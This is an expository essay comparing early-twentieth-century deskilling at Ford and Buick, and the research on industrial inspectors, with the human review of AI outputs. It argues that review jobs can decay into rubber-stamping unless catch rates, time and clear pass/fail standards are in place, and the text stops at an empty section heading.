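# Assembly-line deskilling and the human review of AI outputs

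## The comparison between assembly work and AI review

Many people now earn part of their living by checking machine output, and translators were among the first. Agencies that supply television subtitles used to pay freelancers to translate the dialogue from scratch. Many now run it through machine translation or an AI model and pay a freelancer to correct the draft, a job the trade calls machine translation post-editing. Sarah O'Connor, who interviewed translators for her 2026 book *We Are Not Machines*, reports in the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* that one big agency offered $5 per minute of video for translation and cut the rate to $1.50 when it moved to post-editing.

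To earn the same at that rate, a translator has to get through more than three minutes of video in the time that one minute used to take. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told O'Connor that a thorough check means reading the source and the draft side by side, and that this is "two or three times harder than pure translation work". Many experienced translators refuse to do it, so people with less skill and experience take their place. O'Connor hears that more companies are starting to drop the human check.

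In *Inside the great deprofessionalisation*, a review of O'Connor's book, Dunn (2026) traces this kind of work back to Henry Ford and the engineer Frederick Taylor. In *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor told managers to break skilled work into small pieces and leave nothing to the worker's initiative. Baumgarten and Bourgadel, in *Digitalisation neo Taylorism and translation*, call post-editing and similar platform work "digital neo-Taylorism".

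Early twentieth-century factories split skilled work into tasks that almost anyone could learn in a day. Employers could do the same to the work of reviewers, the people who check an AI system's outputs or actions and can reject them. Review would then become quick approval that catches few errors. This matters because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect when something has gone wrong, and many companies have a qualified person check an output before it takes effect.

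The answer may also depend on the work being reviewed. Anyone who knows both languages can spot a mistranslated subtitle. Other work is hard to evaluate, meaning that even a careful and competent reviewer cannot reliably judge it in the time available.

### Why split work costs less

Task decomposition means splitting work into smaller tasks that different people, or the same person at different times, can do separately. Adam Smith explained that this is profitable because workers grow more dexterous, lose no time switching tasks, and invent better tools. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, thought in 1832 that Smith had left out the most important reason. An employer who splits the work can buy exactly the amount of skill each part needs.

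Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which two need a worker who costs $30 an hour and eight need only a worker who costs $10. If one person does everything, that person must be able to do the hardest part, so the employer pays $30 for all ten hours, or $300. If two people share the job, the employer pays $60 for the hard hours and $80 for the easy ones, a total of $140, even though nobody works any faster.

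Babbage, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, wrote that it would be wasteful to have a man who could earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles turn a wheel for sixpence. He thought the same principle held for mental work. His evidence came from France, where the government had ordered a vast set of mathematical tables after the Revolution. Gaspard de Prony, who ran the project, had come across Smith's chapter on pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulae. Seven or eight good calculators turned the formulae into numbers and passed them on to a group of sixty to eighty people, who only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than the members who knew more.

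So narrow, low-skilled mental work can be accurate. But Prony's calculators were doing arithmetic, which is easier to check than many other kinds of work. They could verify the sums without redoing them, and two workshops computed the same tables separately so that each could check the other. Arithmetic allows a pass/fail test, an explicit standard for one part of the work that a person can apply without understanding the whole. For example, a person can check whether a column of figures matches its duplicate. Comparing two translations of a joke doesn't provide such a test, because there are many correct ways to translate it and two good translators will rarely agree word for word.

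Splitting a job also loses time whenever work passes from one person to the next, which Babbage's principle leaves out. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) includes this loss in a model of a firm that can divide its production steps into jobs however it likes. Narrower jobs lower the firm's wage bill but add hand-offs. In the ten-hour example, the split saves $160, so it stops being worthwhile once hand-offs cost more than that.

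In the model's example, a firm that once employed several skilled people in sequence might let AI do most of the steps and hire a single lower-skill worker to oversee them and validate the result. The intermediate steps then run from machine to machine, and the worker judges only the final output. Whether this is profitable depends partly on how much easier it is to verify the work than to do it. Checking need not be poorly paid in the model. Demirer and colleagues mention the record producer Rick Rubin, who says he has no technical ability and that artists pay him for confidence in his own taste. In their account, AI can raise or lower the demand for skilled labour, depending on which steps it takes over.

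### Skill in the job and skill in the person

Deskilling means redesigning a job so that it needs less skill. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as leaving humans with work that requires less skill than the original job did. Skill decay, by contrast, is a person's loss of an ability through lack of practice. Crowston and Bolici describe a company whose accountants had relied on automated software for so long that they could no longer carry out one accounting process without it. The company discovered this when it replaced the software.

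Many writers use "deskilling" for both the simplification of a job and the decay of a worker's skill. An agency can deskill a job overnight by changing what it orders and what it pays. Skill decay is slower, and it can happen to someone whose title, salary and official duties stay the same. The translators' case is mainly deskilling, because the experienced ones left with their abilities intact. It is an odd example, though, because by Rawson's account a thorough check takes more effort than the old job. The agencies stopped paying for that much effort and now pay for quicker work.

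The classic account of deskilling is Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman, an American Marxist, argued that management separates planning from execution by gathering the knowledge of how to do the work into its own offices and sending instructions back to the shop floor. According to *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), he concluded that employers spend less on training and wages, workers lose sight of the whole process, and managers gain control over how people work. The Next Layer's review of the book, also titled *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, quotes his verdict that hand and brain become "not just separated, but divided and hostile". Later theorists complicated the thesis, but it remains the usual starting point.

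Judging AI outputs can be divided into planning and execution, the two parts of work that Braverman distinguished, even though judging is mental work. One person in an office writes a description of a good output, and another applies it to item after item. If employers can divide review this way, it is as open to deskilling as lathe work.

Crowston and Bolici discuss an AI system that proposed billing codes for medical records, which they interpret as neither lowering nor raising the skill the job needed. Everyone who used it worked faster, but experienced coders gained the most because they could tell more quickly whether a proposed code was right. Their skill at coding helped them check the system's work, so an employer who replaced them with novices would have lost something.

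The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about an "irony of automation" concerns skill decay. Engineers automate as much of a process as they can and leave a person to watch it and step in when it fails. Stepping in takes practised skill and a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. People get both from running the process themselves, which the machine now does. As the machine improves, its supervisor gets less practice and is less prepared for the failures that remain.

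Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* raises the same worry about a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when the lawyer would stop noticing that a strategically important clause is missing. Nobody knows the answer for real lawyers, and it presumably varies with how much drafting they did before they began reviewing.

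### How to recognise rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping is approving items almost regardless of whether they are good or bad. The approval rate cannot show whether this is happening.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty. Two reviewers look at all 1,000 and each reject 50. The first rejects 40 faulty outputs and ten good ones. The second rejects outputs at random and catches two or three faulty ones. Both have approved 95% of the outputs, so a manager who sees only that figure cannot tell them apart. But their catch rates, the share of faulty outputs that each rejects, are 80% and about 5%. Roughly one in a hundred of the outputs the first reviewer approved is faulty, compared with one in twenty for the second, which is the same rate as before the review.

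The catch rate should be read alongside the share of good items rejected, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault. The careful reviewer rejects 80% of the bad items and about 1% of the good ones, while the random reviewer rejects about 5% of each. When the two shares are nearly equal, the approval is a rubber stamp, however much time the reviewer spent. A high approval rate may still be proper if the system seldom makes mistakes.

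But measuring a catch rate costs money, because somebody has to know which items were faulty, either by planting faults or by rechecking a sample more carefully. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, recommends that government offices run a test of this kind to check whether staff still detect the system's failures after using it repeatedly. Legislators have often required less. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, describes a 2025 Virginia law that requires some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, and bills that exempt a business from disclosing that it used AI if there is any human review at all. Both reviewers in the example would satisfy rules like these.

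Two weaknesses of attention lower the catch rate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer one watches. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or missed what the system had missed. Their error rates were around 55%, even though they could have checked the information they needed. A more reliable machine probably makes both problems worse, because people trust it more and its faults are rarer.

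### The prediction and how to test it

Put together, these arguments yield a prediction about AI review:

1. Splitting work is cheaper, because the employer pays for high skill only where a task needs it.
2. Split work needs less skill, so the employer can hire people with less training and pay them less.
3. The same pressure acts on review. Once drafts cost almost nothing, the reviewer is the expensive part of the process, and the employer has reason to divide the checking and hurry it.
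4. People who do narrow, repetitive checking lose attention.
5. Their approval then says little about quality.

Babbage's arithmetic supports the first step of the argument well enough, though hand-offs limit how far it applies. The step from cheap, narrow checking to worthless approval is doubtful, because Prony's adders did narrow, repetitive work all day and did it accurately. The prediction holds only if AI review differs from their work in some way that matters, and the most likely difference is that AI review lacks a pass/fail test.

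Several writers argued for parts of this prediction in 2026, most of them starting from the volume of output. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, report that someone with an AI tool can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. They estimate that a document's author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these proportions have now more than reversed. They expect some overloaded experts to resign and less senior colleagues, who are readier to trust the machine, to sign off the reports quickly, which would deskill the work through turnover, as among the translators.

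*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states conditions under which review becomes nominal: reviewers or their organisation are blamed for detected errors, review capacity grows slowly, and outsiders can easily submit more material. Once volume persistently exceeds capacity, people go on approving without real scrutiny. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives an economic explanation. Producing another output costs very little, but proper accountability requires somebody to attend to the particular case, so organisations keep up the appearance of responsibility by placing a human reviewer in the process. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that such reviewers may lack the time, evidence or authority to do more. Mitchell and colleagues add approval fatigue, in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop reading them closely.

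Most of this is argument, and the writers say so. Mitchell and colleagues call their work a position paper, Kasneci and Kasneci offer theirs as a perspective without new measurements, and Tate and Yang draw on a panel discussion for business students. Some of the pessimism rests on an older survey. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts, Green examined 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people largely cannot do what the policies require. This is a serious finding about the policies, but it leaves open whether a better-designed job would let people do more. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the work design of oversight an overlooked dimension.

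O'Connor's own reporting contains a counterexample. Experienced software developers gave her a more positive account than the translators did, saying that with AI writing the code, they spend more time on the larger picture and on their own taste and creativity. Her co-writer attributes the difference to which part of the job the machine does. In this account, AI took over the creative problem in translation and left the routine work to people, whereas in programming it took over the typing. If that is right, the prediction could hold in one occupation and fail in another.

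Six questions help to tell which, and the translators show how they work:

- **How small is the unit of work?** A post-editor may still handle a whole programme, but works through it as a series of corrections to someone else's lines.
- **What standard does the reviewer check it against?** The source text, plus the translator's own sense of what reads well. There is no pass/fail test for most of it.
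- **How much time does the reviewer have?** Less than a third of the old time per minute of video, for a subtitler on the $1.50 rate who wants to keep the same hourly income.
- **Can the reviewer stop the work?** Post-editors can correct what they see. The agency decides whether to have a human check at all.
- **How many faults does the reviewer catch?** The translators describe stress, boredom and speed, and none of that amounts to a catch rate.
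- **What happens to the reviewer's skill?** Many experienced people refuse the work and leave the market. Whether those who stay lose their ability to translate is a separate matter, and it would take years to find out.

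## Ford's Highland Park plant, 1908 to 1914

In 1908 the Ford Motor Company had 450 employees and built 10,607 cars. It bought its parts from outside machine shops. The parts were not very precise, so workers at Ford had to shape each one to fit, which took a metalworker's judgement. Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, report that in 1910 roughly two-thirds of the workforce were foremen or mechanics whom the company rated skilled or highly skilled. Across American industry at the time, such men largely decided how to do their own work and often hired and paid their own helpers.

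Ford's plant in Highland Park, Michigan, is the standard example of deskilling. By early 1908 Henry Ford had settled on one design, the Model T, and decided to make nothing else. By 1913 the company had about 14,000 workers and built 248,307 cars, and most jobs at the plant no longer needed a craftsman.

### How Ford's engineers split the work

Ford first tried the assembly line on the flywheel magneto, which generates the current for the engine's spark. One man used to assemble the whole magneto, in about 20 minutes according to Ford and Crowther's *My Life and Work* (1922). Around 1 April 1913, the company divided the job into 29 operations along a line, and the time fell to 13 minutes 10 seconds. In 1914, the engineers raised the line by eight inches, which cut the time to seven minutes. They then tested different line speeds. Sixty inches a minute was too fast and 18 was too slow, but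 44 reduced the time to five minutes.

These figures are minutes of labour, summed over everyone who worked on the magneto. Some accounts mistake such figures for the time between finished products. The Henry Ford museum's article *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021), written by one of its curators, states that the lines turned out a finished Model T every 93 minutes, but a plant that built 248,307 cars in a year must have finished hundreds a day.

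Splitting the magneto job probably saved less labour than the totals suggest. Ford and Crowther also write that the lone assembler finished 35 to 40 magnetos in a nine-hour day, or one every 13½ to 15½ minutes, not every 20. If the daily count is right, dividing the job into 29 operations saved between 2% and 15% of the labour, and changing the line's height and speed saved far more. Those later savings still depended on the split, because it is hard to set a common pace for men who each build a whole magneto.

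The first big saving in chassis assembly came from moving the work. Men who assembled the chassis on one spot needed an average of 12 hours 28 minutes of labour. The company then tried dragging it along a 250-foot track with a rope and windlass, while six assemblers walked beside it and took parts from piles along the way. This cut the labour to 5 hours 50 minutes. In early 1914 the engineers raised the work to waist height, using two lines at slightly different heights to suit taller and shorter squads, and divided the work further. Labour fell to 1 hour 33 minutes.

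The finished chassis line had 45 stations. The first men fastened mudguard brackets to the frame, the engine arrived at the tenth station, and at the last the car drove out into the street. One man put in a bolt, another put on its nut and a third tightened it. The company also divided the assembly of the engine, formerly one man's job, into 84 operations. Dividing the labour by the number of operations gives a rough idea of how small the tasks became:

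| Assembly | Labour before | Labour after | Operations | Average per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magneto | about 20 min | 5 min | 29 | 10 seconds |
| Engine | 9 h 54 min | 5 h 56 min | 84 | 4 minutes |
| Chassis | 12 h 28 min | 1 h 33 min | 45 | 2 minutes |

A man with one ten-second task would repeat it nearly three thousand times in an eight-hour day.

Under the old method, workers spent much of their time walking. A foreman timed the men who joined pistons to their rods and found that they spent four hours of a nine-hour day moving about to collect parts and put finished ones aside. An employer can remove that kind of waste without making the work less skilled. A reviewer at a screen loses little time this way, so dividing up review probably won't bring savings in time on Ford's scale.

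### How the company removed judgement

A small task can still require skill if it calls for judgement, and Ford's engineers took separate steps to remove the need for judgement. The clearest example is the hardening of steel tools, which works only at the right temperature. The old-time hardener was an expert who had to judge that temperature himself. Ford and Crowther call this hit-or-miss and marvel that he was right so often. The company installed a pyrometer to measure the furnace's temperature, kept it out of the worker's sight, and used coloured electric lights to signal to him.

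The man at the furnace no longer needed to know the right heat for the steel, though somebody still did, and he could not learn it by watching the dial. The change probably improved the steel, because an instrument reads temperature more reliably than a person can judge it. To deskill a reviewer of AI outputs in the same way, an employer would need an instrument that measures whatever the reviewer judges, and none exists for something like the quality of a translated joke.

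Machines took over other skilled tasks outright. Fitting and soldering a radiator's 95 tubes by hand took skill and patience, until the company built a machine that made 1,200 radiator cores in eight hours. In 1910, men did everything in the foundry by hand. By 1922, only about 5% of the foundry's workers were thoroughly skilled. The others each performed a single operation, which Ford and Crowther thought anybody could learn within two days.

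### Where the skill went

According to Ford's 1922 account, 43% of all jobs took no more than a day to learn, and another 36% took no more than a week. Only 14% took between a month and a year, and 1% took from one to six years. That last group included toolmaking and die sinking, which means cutting the steel forms that shape metal parts.

Comparing these figures with the two-thirds of 1910 does not reliably measure the loss of skill. The 1910 figure counts men by how the company rated them, while the later ones count jobs by training time, eight years after the chassis line was complete. By then Ford also made many parts that it had once bought, so the later figures cover work that outside shops did in 1910. Still, it is hard to doubt that the work came to require less skill. Raff and Summers quote an engineering student who worked at Ford one summer and found that most jobs took five to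 ten minutes to master. They also quote Horace Arnold and Fay Faurote, two journalists who described the plant in detail in 1915, as saying that the company wanted machine operators "who have nothing to unlearn".

Ford denied the charge that he took skill out of work. "We have put in skill," he wrote, meaning skill in planning, management and tool building, which he said benefited the unskilled man. Some of the evidence supports him. Designing the radiator machine and working out the 84 engine operations took skill, and Raff and Summers report that the number of supervisors rose sharply relative to the workforce between 1913 and 1915. Ford also employed toolmakers and pattern makers whom he considered as good as any in the world.

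Deskilling refers to particular jobs. Assembling magnetos needed less skill after 1913, however much skill the toolroom needed, and few people could move to the toolroom if only 1% of jobs took more than a year to learn. Ford and Crowther say that their principles of assembly reduced "the necessity for thought on the part of the worker". Ford describes skill moving from the shop floor to the people who plan, which is also what Braverman complained of. They largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether the worker was better off.

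The separation of planning from doing was never complete. One Polish machine operator, who spoke no English, showed that his cutting tool would last longer at a different angle. Several workers spent about a year developing an oven that hardened camshafts without warping them. The company employed 37 men to straighten camshafts in 1918, and in 1921 it needed only eight for the whole operation, although it was making many more cars.

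Some skilled people also took jobs that did not use their skills. Ford kept cards on which workers could record a previous trade. When he once wanted a Swiss watchmaker, he used the cards to find one, who was running a drill press. The company found a bricklayer for its furnaces in the same way. An employer can draw on such skills only as long as new workers keep arriving with trades they learned elsewhere and still remember. The same is true of a company that hires experienced professionals to approve AI drafts.

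### Turnover and the five-dollar day

Ford believed that most people liked repetitive work, or at least did not mind it. His favourite example was a man who had spent eight years shaking gears in a vat of oil, had saved about $40,000, and refused every better job. The company's records for 1913 suggest that many others felt differently. That year it hired 50,448 men to keep an average workforce of 13,623, an annual turnover of 370%. A rate of 200% was common in Detroit. On an average day about 10% of the workforce stayed away, and the company had to find 1,300 or 1,400 substitutes who had not done those tasks before. Most of those who left in March 1913 never formally resigned, and the company struck them off after they missed five days in a row.

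Monotony was one suspected cause. One labourer predicted that if he went on fitting Nut No. 86 for another 86 days, he would be "Nut No. 86 in the Pontiac bughouse" (asylum). But when the company asked its personnel manager, John R. Lee, to investigate in the summer of 1913, he blamed long hours, low wages, bad housing, poor shop conditions and, perhaps most of all, the way foremen treated their men.

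The moving line cannot have been the main cause, since most production workers were not yet on one in late 1913. By then, as Raff and Summers point out, routine work had spread, with single-purpose machines, narrow jobs, and a pace that depended increasingly on the needs of assembly. Jobs had become narrow before most of them were moved onto the assembly line that people now associate with deskilling.

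In October 1913 Lee raised wages by 15%, simplified the pay scales and took away foremen's power to fire workers. Turnover fell, then apparently rose again in November and December. In January 1914 the company cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raised minimum daily pay from about $2.34 to $5 for workers who qualified. To qualify, a worker had to be a man over 22 and, from that autumn, to have been with the company for six months. He also had to satisfy inspectors who visited his home to check on his drinking, cleanliness and savings. About a week after the announcement, in near-zero weather, 12,000 men looking for work rushed the plant, and the police turned a fire hose on them.

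Turnover dropped to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915. Daily absence fell from 10% to 2.5% between October 1913 and October 1914. A recession reached Detroit during those months and caused some of these declines, because people hold on to jobs in a recession. Raff has estimated that the recession may explain up to half of the fall in turnover between 1913 and 1914.

Part of the prediction about AI review is that work needing less skill will also pay less. At Highland Park, pay doubled even though the jobs had become simpler. Raff and Summers found that training costs did not explain the raise. The jobs were so quick to learn that replacing a man cost at most about a week's pay, or $30. At that figure, lower turnover saved the company about 16 cents per worker per day, while the raise cost up to $2.66.

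Raff and Summers find the higher pay better explained by the fact that tasks now depended on one another. One careless or absent man could hold up many others, and workers who resented the company could slow the whole plant. Higher pay made workers more diligent and obedient. William Klann, a production foreman, recalled that management wanted twice the work for twice the wages, so the foremen "simply turned up the speed of the lines". Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker rose by 40% to 70% beyond its existing trend after the change, but the company was also improving its machinery, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the wage.

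An employer may pay well for simple work when mistakes in it are expensive. A company that depends on people to check its AI system's output might do the same. But Ford could easily see when a worker was absent or falling behind on the line. A reviewer who approves everything is harder to notice, because they still arrive on time and keep up with the queue.

### How general the pattern was

Highland Park was an extreme case even for its time. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2023) takes a wider view, using a survey that the US Department of Labor published in 1899, before Ford's company existed. Congress had asked how machinery affected the productivity of labour. The department's agents took hundreds of precisely described products, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade lace shoes, and recorded every operation in making them, first in a modern factory and then by old hand methods.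 They noted who did each operation and how long it took. For most of the hand methods, they had to find people who remembered them.

Atack and colleagues matched 4,398 operations, or small groups of operations, between hand and factory production. They sorted the workers' job titles by skill and counted an operation as deskilled if less-skilled people did a larger share of it in the factory. About 36% of operations met this definition. Skilled manual workers did 43% of the work in hand production but only 12% in the factory, with each operation counting equally.

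They then asked how much of this came from powered machinery, most of it driven by steam. A simple comparison of powered and unpowered operations might mislead, because owners installed machines where they expected them to be profitable. The researchers therefore gave a colleague who knew the history of technology only a list of the verbs describing the hand operations, and asked which of these activities anyone could have mechanised by the end of the nineteenth century. The colleague judged that cutting and sewing could be mechanised but overseeing and marking could not. These answers help to predict which operations got machines and do not depend on owners' choices, so the researchers used only the differences in mechanisation that the answers predicted.

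By this method, powering an operation raised its chance of deskilling by about ten percentage points. The factories had powered 55% of the operations, so power accounts for about 5.6 of the 36 percentage points, or 16% of the deskilling. A plain regression puts that share at 7%. Atack and colleagues estimated 7% to 15% in the earlier working-paper version.

Division of labour seems to have mattered more than mechanization. The average worker performed about half of a product's operations in the hand workshops and about 9% in the factories. This difference accounts for roughly 45% of the deskilling, although the researchers do not claim that this estimate is causal. In the raw figures, a quarter of the operations passed entirely from skilled to less-skilled workers even where the factory used no powered machine, compared with a third where it used one.

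The 45% figure needs some care, because job titles are a rough measure of skill. A shoemaker who works alone counts as skilled even while cutting out a sock lining. When a factory gives that task to an operative, the data show deskilling, although cutting linings may always have been easy. Some of the deskilling that Atack and colleagues measured therefore probably reflects Babbage's principle, with employers no longer paying a craftsman's wage for the easy parts of a craft. This kind of deskilling need not make the product worse. A company does the same thing when it has a junior employee check the dates and sums in a report and an expert check the argument.

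The survey also probably overstates how far deskilling had gone in manufacturing as a whole, because its products are not a representative sample and the agents chose the most advanced factories they could find.

Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, used census records to follow occupations from 1850 to 1910. In manufacturing, the share of skilled manual workers fell from 39% to 23%. The share of machine operatives and labourers rose from 58% to 65%, and that of white-collar workers rose faster, from 3% to 12%. Katz and Margo call this hollowing out, because the middle shrank while both ends grew. This pattern fits Ford's claim that skill had moved into planning and management, although most of the white-collar growth after 1880 was in clerical and sales jobs.

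The average job in the country became more skilled even as manufacturing jobs were deskilled. Skilled manual workers made up about 12% of all workers in both 1850 and 1910, partly because growing towns needed builders. Over the same period, low-skilled jobs fell from 58% of the total to 52% as farm labouring declined, and white-collar jobs rose from 7% to 20%.

Occupational figures cannot show whether a job became simpler while keeping its name. *Deciphering Prometheus* (1983), the sociologist Kenneth Spenner's review of the evidence on Braverman's thesis, centers on the distinction between changes in the content of jobs and changes in the mix of jobs. Both affect the overall level of skill, and they can move it in opposite directions. Spenner found no clear overall decline in skill. Paul Attewell's *What Is Skill?* (1990) discusses a problem with the word "skill". People stop noticing abilities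 that nearly everyone has, so a job can look unskilled merely because its skills are common.

Michael Burawoy objected that Braverman had left out what workers do. For *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) he worked as a machine operator in a Chicago engine plant, where the men turned their piece-rate targets into a game they called "making out". They kept some control over their pace, but by playing the game they went along with the system. Raff and Summers mention a similar finding from a 1931 study of car factories, where workers on even the most routine jobs managed to restrict output together.

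After these criticisms, Braverman's claim holds as a tendency but not as a law. Employers often gain by splitting skilled work, and in manufacturing they did so on a large scale, but new skilled jobs appeared elsewhere and workers kept more discretion than employers had planned. Ford's example alone therefore doesn't show that jobs reviewing AI outputs will become simpler. That depends on whether reviewing can be split up the way building a car can.

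### Why split work still made a working car

A worker who only tightened one nut did not know whether the engine would run. Ford did not ask him to know, and it rated each department by parts produced per worker, which rewarded speed. The cars worked because engineers had made sure the parts would fit before they reached him.

Womack writes in *Book Value* (2013) that Ford had a go/no-go gauge for every part and shared the gauges with every supplier. A go/no-go gauge for a shaft has two openings, one slightly wider than the other, and a good shaft fits through only the wider one. This pass/fail test takes a few seconds.

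Suppose one gauge passes shafts between 0.999 and 1.001 inches thick, and another passes holes between 1.002 and 1.004 inches wide. The tightest pair leaves a gap of 0.001 inches and the loosest a gap of 0.005. If the shaft turns properly with any gap in that range, every shaft that passes will work in every hole that passes, and nobody has to try them together. An engineer needs to understand the engine to choose those numbers, but once somebody has chosen them, parts that pass their separate tests will work together.

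Parts that fit together without filing allowed Ford to do without fitters. "No fitting of any kind is required", Ford and Crowther write of the parts. Such parts also made the moving line possible, because a man with two minutes at a station has no time to file a part until it fits. The Henry Ford describes exact tolerances and full interchangeability as requirements of the line. Womack writes that the powered line came last, in the spring of 1914, after the gauges and the standardised work. Faults that got past a test also tended to show up at the next stage. Defective piston assemblies came back from the engine line until the company put an inspector at the end of the piston bench.

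The tests were hard to develop. Brand, in *Maintenance*, traces them to arms manufacture and says that this degree of uniformity took more than a century of work on precision. The 1923 *Ford Dealers Handbook* credits a staff of chemists and metallurgists with setting the specifications for each part. The unskilled jobs at Highland Park depended on this skilled work, most of which others had finished before the worker arrived.

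AI review can borrow the method wherever sound parts guarantee a sound whole. One reviewer can check that every figure in a report matches its source, and another can check the arithmetic. But every clause of a contract can pass its own test even though two of them contradict each other or the one the client most needed is missing. No one has worked out tolerances for clauses that would guarantee a sound contract. If a company splits a contract's review into small checks, such a fault will get through even if each person does the job accurately.

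Even for cars, the tests guaranteed less than Ford wanted. He admitted that no two Model Ts behaved quite alike on the road. Men who had driven hundreds of them told him that after driving a new one for an hour, they could pick it out from others by driving it, but not by looking at it.

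## Factory inspectors and baggage screeners

At first, nobody inspected the pistons and connecting rods that Ford's men joined at Highland Park. Each man did the whole job himself. He pushed the pin out of the piston, oiled the pin, slipped the rod into place, pushed the pin back through both, tightened one screw and opened another. Ford and Crowther call this a very simple operation, yet many of the assemblies came back from the engine line as defective.

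The foreman split the job into three parts, put three men on each side of a bench and placed an inspector at the end. These seven men turned out 2,600 assemblies in eight hours, which gave the inspector about 11 seconds for each. Ford and Crowther write that each assembly had previously taken three minutes and five seconds, a pace at which one man makes 175 in a nine-hour day. Their statement that 28 men together made only 175 a day must therefore be wrong. Daily output per man roughly doubled, from 175 to about 370, even though the inspector assembled nothing. Ford and Crowther give no count of defects before or after the change, so it is unclear how many the inspector caught.

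The chassis line had an inspector too. Assembly Magazine reprints Arnold and Faurote's list of the stations, in which one man "tags defects" two stations before the end. He apparently marked faults for someone else to repair and did not stop the line.

### Buick's inspection budget

Buick, another Detroit-era carmaker, planned its inspection more systematically. *Inspection Methods*, a paper from the Society of Automotive Engineers, explains that apprenticeships were disappearing and that Buick paid unskilled assemblers by the piece. Such workers earn more by working faster, so Buick, like Ford, relied on accurate parts instead of skilled fitting. With adequate inspection, it could hold parts to closer limits and use cheaper labour to assemble them. Inspection replaced some of the skill assemblers no longer had. Buick made checking a separate job, although other manufacturers have since asked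 assemblers to check their own work.

Its officials thought poor accuracy was inexcusable if each inspector covered no more than 15 production workers. At that ratio, inspection takes about 6% of the labour. The officials then gave each plant its own inspection allowance, from about one inspection hour per ten production hours in the engine plant to about one per 34 in the iron foundry. The inspectors' chiefs reported directly to the general superintendent, which presumably made it harder for a foreman with a quota to overrule them.

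Buick's inspectors checked every major part the company made but only a tenth of the parts it bought. If they found a faulty bought part, they checked them all. This method catches bad batches more reliably than occasional faults. If five parts in a batch of 100 are faulty, a random sample of ten misses all five 58% of the time. If 20 are faulty, it misses them all only about 10% of the time. A company that spot-checks its AI system's output faces the same odds.

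### How a gauge replaces judgement

Buick's inspectors mostly used go/no-go gauges, the kind that Ford shared with its suppliers. An inspector without one has to measure a shaft, compare the measurement with the limit and decide whether a slight excess matters, perhaps while a foreman waits for the parts. With the gauge, the inspector only has to check whether the shaft goes in. Buick preferred these gauges because they were quick and set definite limits.

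The gauge itself must be accurate, and somebody has to check it. The Henry Ford's *Worker Using Johansson Gauges in Machine Shop at Ford Motor Company Plant* records that Ford thought this important enough to buy C. E. Johansson, a Swedish maker of precision measuring instruments, in 1923. He moved the company and its founder to Dearborn, Michigan.

An inspector with a gauge also knows where to look. Colin Drury, an engineer who has studied inspection since the 1970s, divides the job into searching for a possible fault and deciding whether it is one. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that a model built from these two steps predicted inspectors' performance well in 10 of 11 sets of data. People are less likely to do well at searching than at deciding. A gauge for the diameter of a shaft removes nearly all the searching and most of the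 deciding. But a crack can be anywhere on the shaft, and a diameter gauge will not detect it.

### What people miss when they have to look

Inspectors make many more errors when the check is complex. See and colleagues put the lowest error rate at about one in a thousand, mainly for very simple accept-or-reject checks. Most inspection tasks are more complex and have error rates of 20% to 30%. Inspectors miss faults much more often than they reject good items, so on these tasks they probably catch around 70% to 80% of faults. Recent studies found that they detected only about half of the defects in liquid penetrant testing, in which an inspector applies a dye that seeps into surface cracks and then looks for the marks it leaves.

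Inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much. See and colleagues recommend at most two hours of continuous inspection. They also complain that the engineers who design a product often write its inspection procedure and wrongly assume that inspectors will catch every defect.

Choosing better inspectors is difficult. Ann Speed, one of the co-authors, has tested more than 1,000 American airport security officers at ten airports. Differences between officers often mattered far more than anything her team changed in the experiments. But no test of eyesight, intelligence or spatial reasoning, alone or combined, explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy at searching bags. An employer therefore has to measure how well people inspect on the job.

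Attention also fades during a long task, an effect called the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth published the classic demonstration in 1948, prompted by radar operators who missed submarines late in a watch. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular jumps, and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later half-hours.

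Mackworth's signals vanished at once. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people who screen bags or mammograms examine an image that stays in view until they move on. His result therefore applies more directly to watching a machine run than to reading a finished document. But automation can turn a job of examining things into one of watching a machine. See and colleagues warn that lapses of vigilance may become more pronounced when a machine finds the defective parts and a person only supervises it.

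### Why people miss rare faults

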